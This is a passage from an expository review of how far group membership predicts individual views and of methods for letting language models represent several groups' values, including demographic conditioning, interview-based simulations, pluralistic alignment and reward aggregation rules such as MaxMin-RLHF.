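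If reliability were 0.5, country would explain nearly half of the real variation in views on sexuality, and knowing a person's country would reduce the typical prediction error by 27% instead of 17%. This seriously qualifies the claim that nationality reveals little about individuals. The uncorrected figure is the right one for predicting survey answers, which include measurement error, but a system that serves someone over time needs to know their lasting views, for which the corrected figure is more relevant.

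Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with a true ICC of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.7, Wilms and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals missed the true value 17% of the time with 25 groups of 40, and 75% of the time with 250 groups of 4. The intervals missed more often because they narrowed around the wrong value.

The proof assumes that errors are independent between people. An error shared by everyone in a country, such as from a clumsy translation, has the opposite effect because it adds to the variation between countries. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the observed one, and researchers can't tell which without checking how reliable each question is and whether it means the same thing in every country.

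### The dispute over nations

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On “Nationology”* that these variance shares are no objection to studying culture through national averages, because culture is collective by definition. Like Schwartz, they rely on averaging to cancel out individual differences. They compare the central tendency that remains to a gravitational field, which pulls on citizens alongside other forces. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the same authors, add in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that comparing societies and comparing individuals are separate traditions with different principles and goals.

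They defend national averages as descriptions of nations, not as guides to individuals. Nations are also more distinct than any single question shows, because small differences add up. Suppose two countries of equal size differ by half a standard deviation on each of many questions, and that within each country, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. We could guess a person's country correctly 60% of the time from one answer, 79% from ten, and 96% from fifty. But knowing the person's country would still reduce the typical error in predicting any one answer by only 3%.

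In *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, Greenfield (2013) accepts that values vary more within countries than between them, but thinks this shows that the nation is often the wrong group to study. She argues that values adapt to conditions such as wealth, schooling and city life, so people in similar circumstances should have similar values, whichever country they live in. She also expects globalisation to have increased variation within countries and reduced it between them, and suggests that Fischer and Schwartz would not have got their result a few decades earlier. She presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

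The evidence on circumstances is mixed. Taras and colleagues found that occupation explained about half of the variation in power distance, far more than country did, even though they used only seven occupational categories. They suggest that, at least in work-related values, a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. For Hofstede's masculinity dimension, which contrasts competition and success with care and quality of life, occupation explained less than country (12.8% against 18.5%). These figures describe sample averages, so occupation would probably explain much less variation between individuals, for the same reason that country does.

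Hanel and colleagues used individual answers and found that values overlapped by an average of 96% between people at different income levels and 84% between people in different countries. Values therefore differed more by country than by income, the opposite of what one would expect if income and education were the main influences. However, the study didn't compare occupations, and its income measure records a person's position within their own country, so it can't capture the effect of living in a rich or poor country.

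Greenfield's historical claim looks weaker. Country explained only 4.2% of the variation in the answers that Hofstede published in 1980, so large differences within countries are not new. Palikot and colleagues also cite Jackson and Medvedev (2024), who found that values about tolerance and self-expression have diverged around the world, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries in the same region have become more alike.

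## Does knowing a person's group help a model predict that person?

Group averages predict individual survey answers only slightly better than one overall average. A language model might make better use of a person's group attributes, because it can combine several of them and take account of the question. For example, a user's age may matter for advice about pensions but not cookery. Demographic conditioning means giving a model such attributes, like age or country, to improve its predictions for that person. Researchers have mostly tested it on judgements about texts, such as whether a comment is toxic, because several public datasets of these judgements record who made each one.

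### Early results

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that annotators' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their labels across ten datasets. Similar characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so they can be very informative about some questions.

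When Hu and Collier gave the profiles to GPT-4, its predictions got slightly worse on three of four datasets and better on the fourth. The main problem seems to have been the profiles rather than the models. On a set of survey questions, profiles helped models more where the profiles explained more of the variation in people's real answers. One model captured 81% of the variation that a regression fitted to those answers could explain.

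In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on annotators' own labels instead of relying on what it already associated with each group. The model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 people who had judged whether comments were toxic. The researchers added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The model predicted people's labels no better with the real groups than with shuffled groups or no groups. For women, the scores out of 100 were 62.23 with no groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups.

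But this model already had about 20 labels from each person. The experiment therefore shows that adding group membership to those labels didn't improve the model's predictions. It doesn't show whether group membership helps predict a person the model has no labels from.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. They used five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had judged texts for qualities such as politeness and safety. When they tested the model on new texts judged by the same people, adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more, and the attributes added nothing once the model had the ID. When they tested the model on new people, the attributes made almost no difference.

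The largest gains were for people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a white man of 70 with a doctorate, his profile identifies him, and the model can learn his individual habits. Attributes did not consistently improve predictions for combinations that many people shared. A developer who tests a system on the same people whose data trained it can therefore conclude that it understands groups when it is only recognising individuals.

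### Tests at three levels

These experiments scored predictions one person at a time. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested predictions for individuals, groups and the whole population. They split each judgement into a population baseline, a group deviation and a residual. Their three datasets contained people's judgements of whether texts were offensive, with averages of 81, 33 and 9 judgements per text. They trained four small language models and prompted nine models of various sizes without training them.

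Each model first estimated what share of a broad population would find a text offensive, then predicted one person's judgement. The researchers compared three versions:

- The first saw only the text.
- The second also saw the person's profile, and predicted whether that person would find the text more or less offensive than the population would.
- The third did the same, but first wrote out some reasoning about how the profile might matter.

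The researchers averaged the predictions for individuals to get predictions for groups and for the population. The table gives the results for the trained models. Balanced accuracy weights offensive and inoffensive labels equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
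| Groups: squared error (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population: squared error (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles did not help the trained models predict individuals, but the models' error for the population fell by more than a third. Results were similar for the prompted models. With profiles and reasoning, their accuracy for individuals barely changed, from 0.587 to 0.588, while their squared error for the population fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

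Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by the residual, the part of a judgement that a profile cannot predict. When a model predicts the average judgement of *n* people, and their residuals are independent with variance σ², then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{\text{error in baseline and deviations}}_{\text{profiles can reduce this}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{profiles cannot reduce this}}$$

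Suppose σ² is 0.20, and profiles reduce the first term from 0.05 to 0.03.

| People averaged | Error without profiles | Error with profiles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 28% |
| 81 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 38% |

The improvement is 0.02 in every row. That is small compared with the residual for one person, but the residual is almost zero when 81 people are averaged. Averaging removes the noise that hid the profiles' contribution, but it does not make the profiles more informative.

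The residual in these datasets is large. The 6.2% maximum mentioned earlier for a single attribute came from the dataset that spans 21 countries. The maximums in the other two were 1.7% and 2.6%. Two annotators agreed on a text 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and being in the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

Models can also help predict differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that simulated respondents got the direction of these differences right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

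### How much of the gain comes from the profiles?

The formula is correct, but it may not explain all of the improvement at the population level. The trained models always gave their most probable output, so a version that saw only the text should have given the same yes or no for every annotator, making its average for each text either 0 or 1. If 43% of people find a text offensive and the model predicts "no" for everyone, the squared error is 0.18. If it predicted "yes" for a random fifth of people, the error would fall to 0.05, even though its predictions would be no better matched to individuals than chance. Profiles let a model's answers vary between annotators, and some of the gain may come from that variation alone.

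Several of Wang and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Balanced accuracy for the population, which depends only on whether the model predicts the majority's answer correctly, hardly changed in the trained models (0.684 without profiles, 0.686 with profiles and reasoning). The models' direct estimates of the share of people who would be offended were also much more accurate than the averages of their individual predictions. Without profiles, the direct estimates had a squared error of 0.045, compared with the 0.075 in the table. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 0.029 without profiles, and 0.028 or 0.030 with them, depending on the format.

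So a developer should probably ask the model directly how a population will react, instead of simulating people one by one. Researchers could measure how much the profiles contribute by shuffling them among annotators, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with groups in 2023.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned real group differences. With reasoning, their predicted deviations matched groups' overall tendencies better than the text-only version's did. Without reasoning, the models mostly predicted no deviation. Some predictions also depended on the text. For example, annotators in Japan called fewer texts offensive than average, but one model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post on a historically sensitive topic.

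But these effects were small. When a group's reaction to a text deviated from its usual tendency, even the best version predicted the direction of the deviation less than four percentage points better than chance. When the researchers replaced the predicted deviations with ones from randomly chosen texts, the final predictions often got no worse. The written reasoning also sometimes relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive remark.

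### What current models do with a stated country

Users often reveal their country without asking a chatbot to adapt to it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested how four models respond to this information, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. They asked each question in the country's language in four ways: with no mention of the country, after a statement such as "I am from Egypt", with an instruction to answer as if from that country, and with a request to predict how someone from that country would answer.

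The researchers measured how far each answer was from the distribution of real answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, which was 0.31 to 0.37 away on average. The table shows how much closer each method brought the answers. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone from there |
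|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Most of the gains are small, but some distance is unavoidable because a single answer can't exactly match a divided population. The answers also changed much more than they improved. When a user mentioned their country, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average but ended up only 0.007 closer to the survey. Three of the four models did best when they had to make an explicit prediction, so they contained some information about national differences that they didn't fully use when a user only mentioned a country. That may be appropriate, since a user who mentions their country hasn't asked what other people there think.

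The models did best on religion and for countries whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They did worst for Britain, Canada and the United States, where only small adjustments were needed. For these three countries, Qwen's predictions improved on about a quarter of the questions and got worse on about 40%.

Models also exaggerated some national differences and missed others. GPT-5.4 overstated how far support for gender equality in Argentina and Canada exceeds the world average, and understated how far it does in Britain. It predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. It also failed to predict China's high trust in institutions.

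Models may behave differently when giving advice than when answering survey questions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India.

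Japan was the exception, with advice to Japanese users 0.43 points *less* individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training data. If so, the models adapted too much to the country. Language had a less consistent effect. When the country was stated in both cases, Claude's advice was slightly less individualist in the user's own language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more so, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference.

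These figures depend heavily on the benchmark, which is a single survey question for each dilemma. For arranged marriage, the question is whether people accept divorce, which is a different matter. Japan also scores as more individualist than the United States on these benchmarks, partly because Japanese respondents accept divorce and are not very religious. The apparent stereotype may therefore come partly from the choice of questions. The two AI judges' scores also correlated at only 0.58. The study is better evidence that models adapt unevenly to a stated country than of the size of the gap in any one country.

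### Simulated groups are too uniform

A model can get a group's average right and still represent its members badly. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect this. First, writers rarely state their own demographic group, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders. A model asked to speak as a member may then imitate what outsiders think of the group. Second, training a model to predict likely text rewards common answers over rare ones, which hides differences among the members.

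Researchers compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups, who answered questions in their own words. They also asked people to answer as if they belonged to another group. On several questions, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision resembled these imitations more than members' own answers. GPT-4, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members.

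Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no such misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where people's identity made little difference to their answers. For open questions, they reduced the problems but could not remove them. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to what group members wrote, and increasing the output's randomness made answers more varied. The models they tested are old, but newer ones still give answers that are too uniform.

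### Interviews instead of profiles

If group labels lead to stereotypes, more information about the individual might help. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. Simulations given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71%.

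Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, objected that the data were not public and that it was hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. They ran 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They gave each simulation the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including personality and reasoning tests. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation measures how well the simulations distinguish between people.

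| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographics and over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while one based on richer data might predict 3 and 5. Both are wrong by one point on average, but only the second puts the people in the right order. A developer could correct the second simulation by subtracting a point from every prediction, but no such adjustment would separate the two people in the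 first. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, and using newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not substantially improve the result.

Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding a comparison with always guessing the most common answer. For each method, the last column of the table shows how much it closes the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

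| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and an interview improved it by about ten. A model trained on participants' answers still did worse with demographics alone (62.2%) than with interviews and surveys (75.2%).

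The two teams probably got different results because they asked about different things. Park and colleagues estimated that participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and that the interviews gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Personality tests are unlikely to reveal as much about someone's view of hiring algorithms. This explanation also fits Park and colleagues' results from five economic games, in which participants decided how to share money or whether to cooperate. Interviews did not improve accuracy in these games, and no simulation did better than predicting the average choice.

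*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) simulated members of an existing survey panel and found that the value of extra information about a person depends on the difficulty of the question. Predictions improved as the model received more information about each person, but on easy questions it achieved nearly all the available accuracy from demographics alone.

Richer information also made the simulations less stereotyped. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers from simulations based on demographics had only 70% of the spread of real participants' answers. With interviews and surveys, this rose to 87%. The demographic simulations also exaggerated how closely attitudes follow political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.57 in these simulations, compared with 0.26 among real participants. Interviews and surveys reduced it to 0.38, which is still too high.

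Collecting this information takes time and money. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But a much shorter conversation may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of conversation, the simulations still predicted 67.1% of answers correctly, almost seven percentage points more than simulations based on demographics.

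## Can a system represent several groups without averaging them together?

The studies described so far mostly predict what people will answer. A developer who knows that users disagree still has to decide what a chatbot should tell them. Pluralistic alignment means representing several sets of values instead of training towards one compromise, and different methods of doing this can lead to very different chatbot answers.

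### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. We can compare them using an example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

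What an ordinary reward model learns from these residents depends on their second choices. Suppose people at both extremes rank exemptions second, and people who rank exemptions first split evenly between the two extremes for their second choice. Exemptions then win 65% of their comparisons on average, against 57.5% for a broad expansion, so exemptions have the higher Borda count and the reward model scores them higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot towards recommending exemptions, although only 30% of residents rank them first.

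A pluralistic chatbot would do one of the following instead:

- **Overton pluralism:** it presents every reasonable answer, so it describes all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in politics for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** it answers from a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asks it to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it reasons consistently from that priority.
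- **Distributional pluralism:** it gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 100 conversations, it recommends a broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions 30 times and no change 20 times.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant part of the population agrees with. If developers set the bar too low, the chatbot creates a false balance between fringe claims and reasonable ones. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose two measures. Coverage is the share of people's actual positions that the chatbot mentions, and validity is the share of the positions it mentions that people actually hold. If a chatbot describes two of the residents' three positions, broad expansion and exemptions, along with two ideas that no resident supports, its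 coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2.

Covering many views is different from giving a centrist answer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

Steerable pluralism suits users who can say what they want, but developers must decide which perspectives to allow and check that the answers represent them faithfully. As the tests that specified a country showed, a model's answers can change a lot without getting much closer to what people in that country think.

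Distributional pluralism is useful to researchers who simulate surveys, but less so to a resident who wants advice, because she gets one position more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues add that the system would often express a harmful opinion if many people held it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is unclear which population to match, that inequality shapes the opinions people express, and that opinions change over time.

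Standard training seems to reduce this third kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from Americans' survey answers before and after alignment training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for a version of Llama 2. The researchers suggest that pretraining rewards a model for giving answers in proportion to how often people write them, while alignment training doesn't. The models are old, but this explanation doesn't depend on their age.

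### Training for the worst-off group

None of these forms settles what to do when everyone has to receive the same text, such as the clinic's leaflet. For a single shared system, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes raising the reward of whichever group the system serves worst.

They began with a limit on ordinary RLHF. If group *u* makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the judges, a single reward model is fitted to the mixture

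$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_u \eta_u\,P_u(A\succ B)$$

Suppose 80% of judges belong to a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers A 10% of the time. The average preference for A across all judges is 74%, which is 16 points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a group with distinctive preferences must get less reward from the shared system than from one trained for it alone. The guaranteed loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the judges shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that the loss is large in practice, and it assumes that scores are weighted sums of fixed features. MaxMin-RLHF also produces one system for everyone, so it changes which group bears the loss without solving the basic problem.

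The method works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups, and start a reward model for each.
2. Assign each judge to the reward model that makes that judge's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own judges. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Let the chatbot produce answers, and find the group whose reward model gives them the lowest average score.
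5. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

Developers can identify the groups from people's choices without knowing anyone's age or country, but they need to know which choices came from the same judge. Ordinary preference data don't include that information.

Step 4 compares scores from different reward models, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding ten points to every score in one group's model would probably keep that group from ever counting as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point and scale, and this choice partly determines whom the system helps.

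In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was a fairly easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of judges with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group came to outnumber the other.

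| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1 in the data, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would have. With equal numbers, the same kind of model predicted both groups' choices reasonably well, so the imbalance caused much of the poor predictions for the minority.

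The results for the finished chatbots were similar. GPT-4 compared their answers with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. For the minority, MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of comparisons, ordinary RLHF with balanced data won 52%, and ordinary RLHF with 10:1 data won 45%. In two other pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced data by only 2 or 3 points. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. MaxMin-RLHF seems clearly better than training on lopsided data, but its advantage over rebalancing the data is uncertain.

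### How the weights decide the outcome

Developers who have a score for each group can combine the scores in several ways. Suppose a chatbot needs one policy on caveats in medical answers, and 80% of its users take no regular medicines while 20% take several. The table gives each policy's value to a typical member of each group, on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | No caveats | Short caveat | Full caveats |
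|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 80% | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Value to the 20% | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Average over all users | **7.4** | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average with equal weight per group | 5.0 | 6.0 | **7.0** |
| Value to the worse-off group | 1 | **6** | 5 |

Each rule ranks a different policy first. Adding up everyone's value ranks the policies in the same order as averaging over all users, with the no-caveat policy first. Equal weighting puts full caveats first, and the worst-case rule puts a short caveat first.

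Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the sum to the worst case:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the value to person *i*, and α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the value to the worst-off person. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the three policies 5.8, 6.0 and 5.6. A moderate penalty on inequality is therefore enough to favour the short caveat here, though only narrowly.

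The result of equal weighting also depends on where developers draw the boundaries between groups. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. If a developer divides the 80% into three age bands with identical preferences, the equally weighted averages become 7, 6 and 6, and the option with no caveats wins.

Such splits don't affect the worst-case rule, but separating out a small unhappy group can. Suppose 1% of users, all from the majority, value a short caveat at 3 and full caveats at 4. If the developer treats them as a separate group, the worst-case rule switches to full caveats for everyone.

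In practice, the rules sometimes give similar results. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as groups and trained a small Gemma model to predict the distribution of answers to survey questions. They combined the countries' rewards by taking the minimum, the maximum, the average, or a weighted combination that favours countries the model has served badly so far. When the reward measured distance from a country's predicted answers, three rules gave the same average distance to two decimal places and the fourth differed by 0.02.

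The gaps were larger when the model had to rank the answers. With one reward, average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.61. The worst-served country scored 0.47 with plain averaging and 0.44 with the minimum rule, so targeting the worst-off country didn't raise its score, though the difference could easily be noise. Srewa and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey questions may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups at once.

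### Rebuilding a population from its groups

Some methods are designed to reproduce a population's whole distribution of answers rather than choose one policy. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses several language models, each trained on texts from a different community. Each model predicts a distribution of answers, and the method averages these distributions with equal weight.

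In September 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used finer groups and allowed for disagreement inside them. For each question and country, their method:

1. selects relevant attributes, always including age and gender and sometimes adding education, religion or ethnicity;
2. combines the attributes into groups, estimates each group's size from public statistics, and removes implausible combinations;
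3. has a language model write several different perspectives for each group;
4. predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, averages these within each group, and then averages across groups.

The method makes its predictions without real survey answers. Wu and colleagues tested it with four open models on 28,763 combinations of country and question from 131 countries, and separately on a subset about health and the environment. The method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance to people's real answers by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism. The table shows the results on the full set for Qwen3-14B.

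| Method | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Asking the model about the country directly | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted by population | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted equally | 0.276 |
| Demographic Pluralism, smaller groups weighted more | 0.276 |

Equal weighting did best overall, helped by relying less on the predictions for larger groups, which Wu and colleagues found tended to be worse. The result therefore isn't evidence that giving groups an equal say is fairer. Weighting by population would reproduce the country's answers exactly if every group's predictions and size were correct. The group sizes are also only approximate, because the method treats attributes such as age and education as independent.

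Allowing for disagreement within groups mattered much more than the weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, generating several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance from 0.314 to 0.211 for countries and from 0.381 to 0.267 for the groups themselves.

Checking each group matters because errors can cancel out in the overall figure. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A. If the groups are the same size, a model that swaps them still gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and colleagues were able to check 79% of their groups against real respondents.

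As in the earlier tests with profiles, part of the gain may come from spreading the predictions out. But predictions stayed concentrated where people largely agreed, and removing the demographic information while keeping several viewpoints usually made the results worse. The groups therefore also seem to contribute to the gain.

### Learning from communities

People choose which online communities to join, so membership may reveal more about their tastes than age or gender does. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected over a million pairs of comments from 187 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. In each pair, one comment had at least twice as many votes as the other even though it was posted later. The researchers trained Llama 2 on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, putting the community's name in front of each question.

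Human judges then guessed which of two answers would get more votes in a given community. They chose the answer from the model given information about the community 46.5% of the time, chose the answer from an ordinary model 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was largest for a conservative politics forum (50.6% against 27.6%). But most of the judges were not regular members, so they were partly guessing at other people's tastes.

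Kumar and colleagues also gave the model the name of a random community from the same broad topic. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those based on the right name only 41% to 48% of the time. So the names were informative, unlike the demographic groups in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, where shuffled groups worked as well as real ones. But the effect was modest. In reward models, adding the name raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% for science.

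In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to learn why communities prefer certain comments. They trained small models to recognise 19 attributes, including humour, formality and Schwartz's ten basic values, then trained a reward model to weight the attributes differently by context. Across 45 communities, the reward model correctly predicted which of two comments got more votes in 84.9% of cases, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% is the relative difference between these figures.

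Most of that lead seems to come from training on Reddit votes, because the best earlier method trained on them reached 83.7%. PrefPalette was trained on comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. A community's taste, or at least its topics, can apparently change quickly enough to make a group model outdated.

The weights are easy to interpret. For example, the model gives a lot of weight to length in a forum where historians answer questions, and to sarcasm in one about malicious compliance. But length had a correlation of only 0.12 with votes in the history forum, so these profiles describe weak tendencies. Both studies also predict a community's total votes, which don't show what any individual member prefers.

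### Ensembles instead of a representative agent

A developer can also reproduce a population without matching its groups. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A single simulated respondent who has to pick one answer can't represent them, but two respondents with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generalise this to many questions. They look for simulated respondents with answers $r_j$, and weights $w_j$, such that

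$$r_{\text{population}}\approx\sum_j w_j\,r_j$$

They show that an ensemble like this can match any population that a single representative agent can, and some that neither a representative agent nor a set of demographic profiles can. Profiles fail if the language model imitates a group badly, whereas an ensemble works as long as its weighted total is right.

To test this, the researchers generated up to 300 varied respondents for each of 14 American surveys. They fitted the weights to real results on 85% of the questions and used them to predict the results on the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for respondents based on census profiles and weighted in the same way. These correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 17 percentage points for each answer option.

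Fitting the weights was essential. When the researchers weighted respondents equally on one survey, the typical error rose from about 9 points to 18. Equal weighting did well in *Demographic Pluralism* partly because that method has no real answers to fit the weights to. But fitted weights don't guarantee better results. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 19 countries, and their own method had the lower distance with all four language models (0.265 to 0.291, against 0.290 to 0.360).

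Respondents generated for one country can help predict another country's answers. Respondents generated for the United States, with weights refitted to some of Hong Kong's answers, predicted Hong Kong's other answers better on average than respondents generated for Hong Kong. The respondents generated for Hong Kong did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most.

This flexibility makes the ensemble hard to interpret. Different sets of respondents can reproduce the same totals, so a weight of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of the population resembles that respondent. The method can estimate how a city would vote on car-free streets, but it doesn't identify the groups whose interests a chatbot should protect.

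### Who chooses the groups?

All of these methods except ensembles need someone to define the groups. Wu and colleagues fixed a list of possible attributes, Kumar and colleagues picked communities by hand, and MaxMin-RLHF requires the number of groups as an input. Each method then summarises the people inside a group, usually with a single reward model or total.

How much disagreement group averages hide depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose half of all users want about 2 caveats and half want about 8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each camp. Giving everyone the overall average of 5 produces a typical error of 3.2, while giving each camp its own average reduces the error to 1. But if the developer groups people by age, and every age group is split evenly between the camps, then every group average is 5 and the error is still 3.2.

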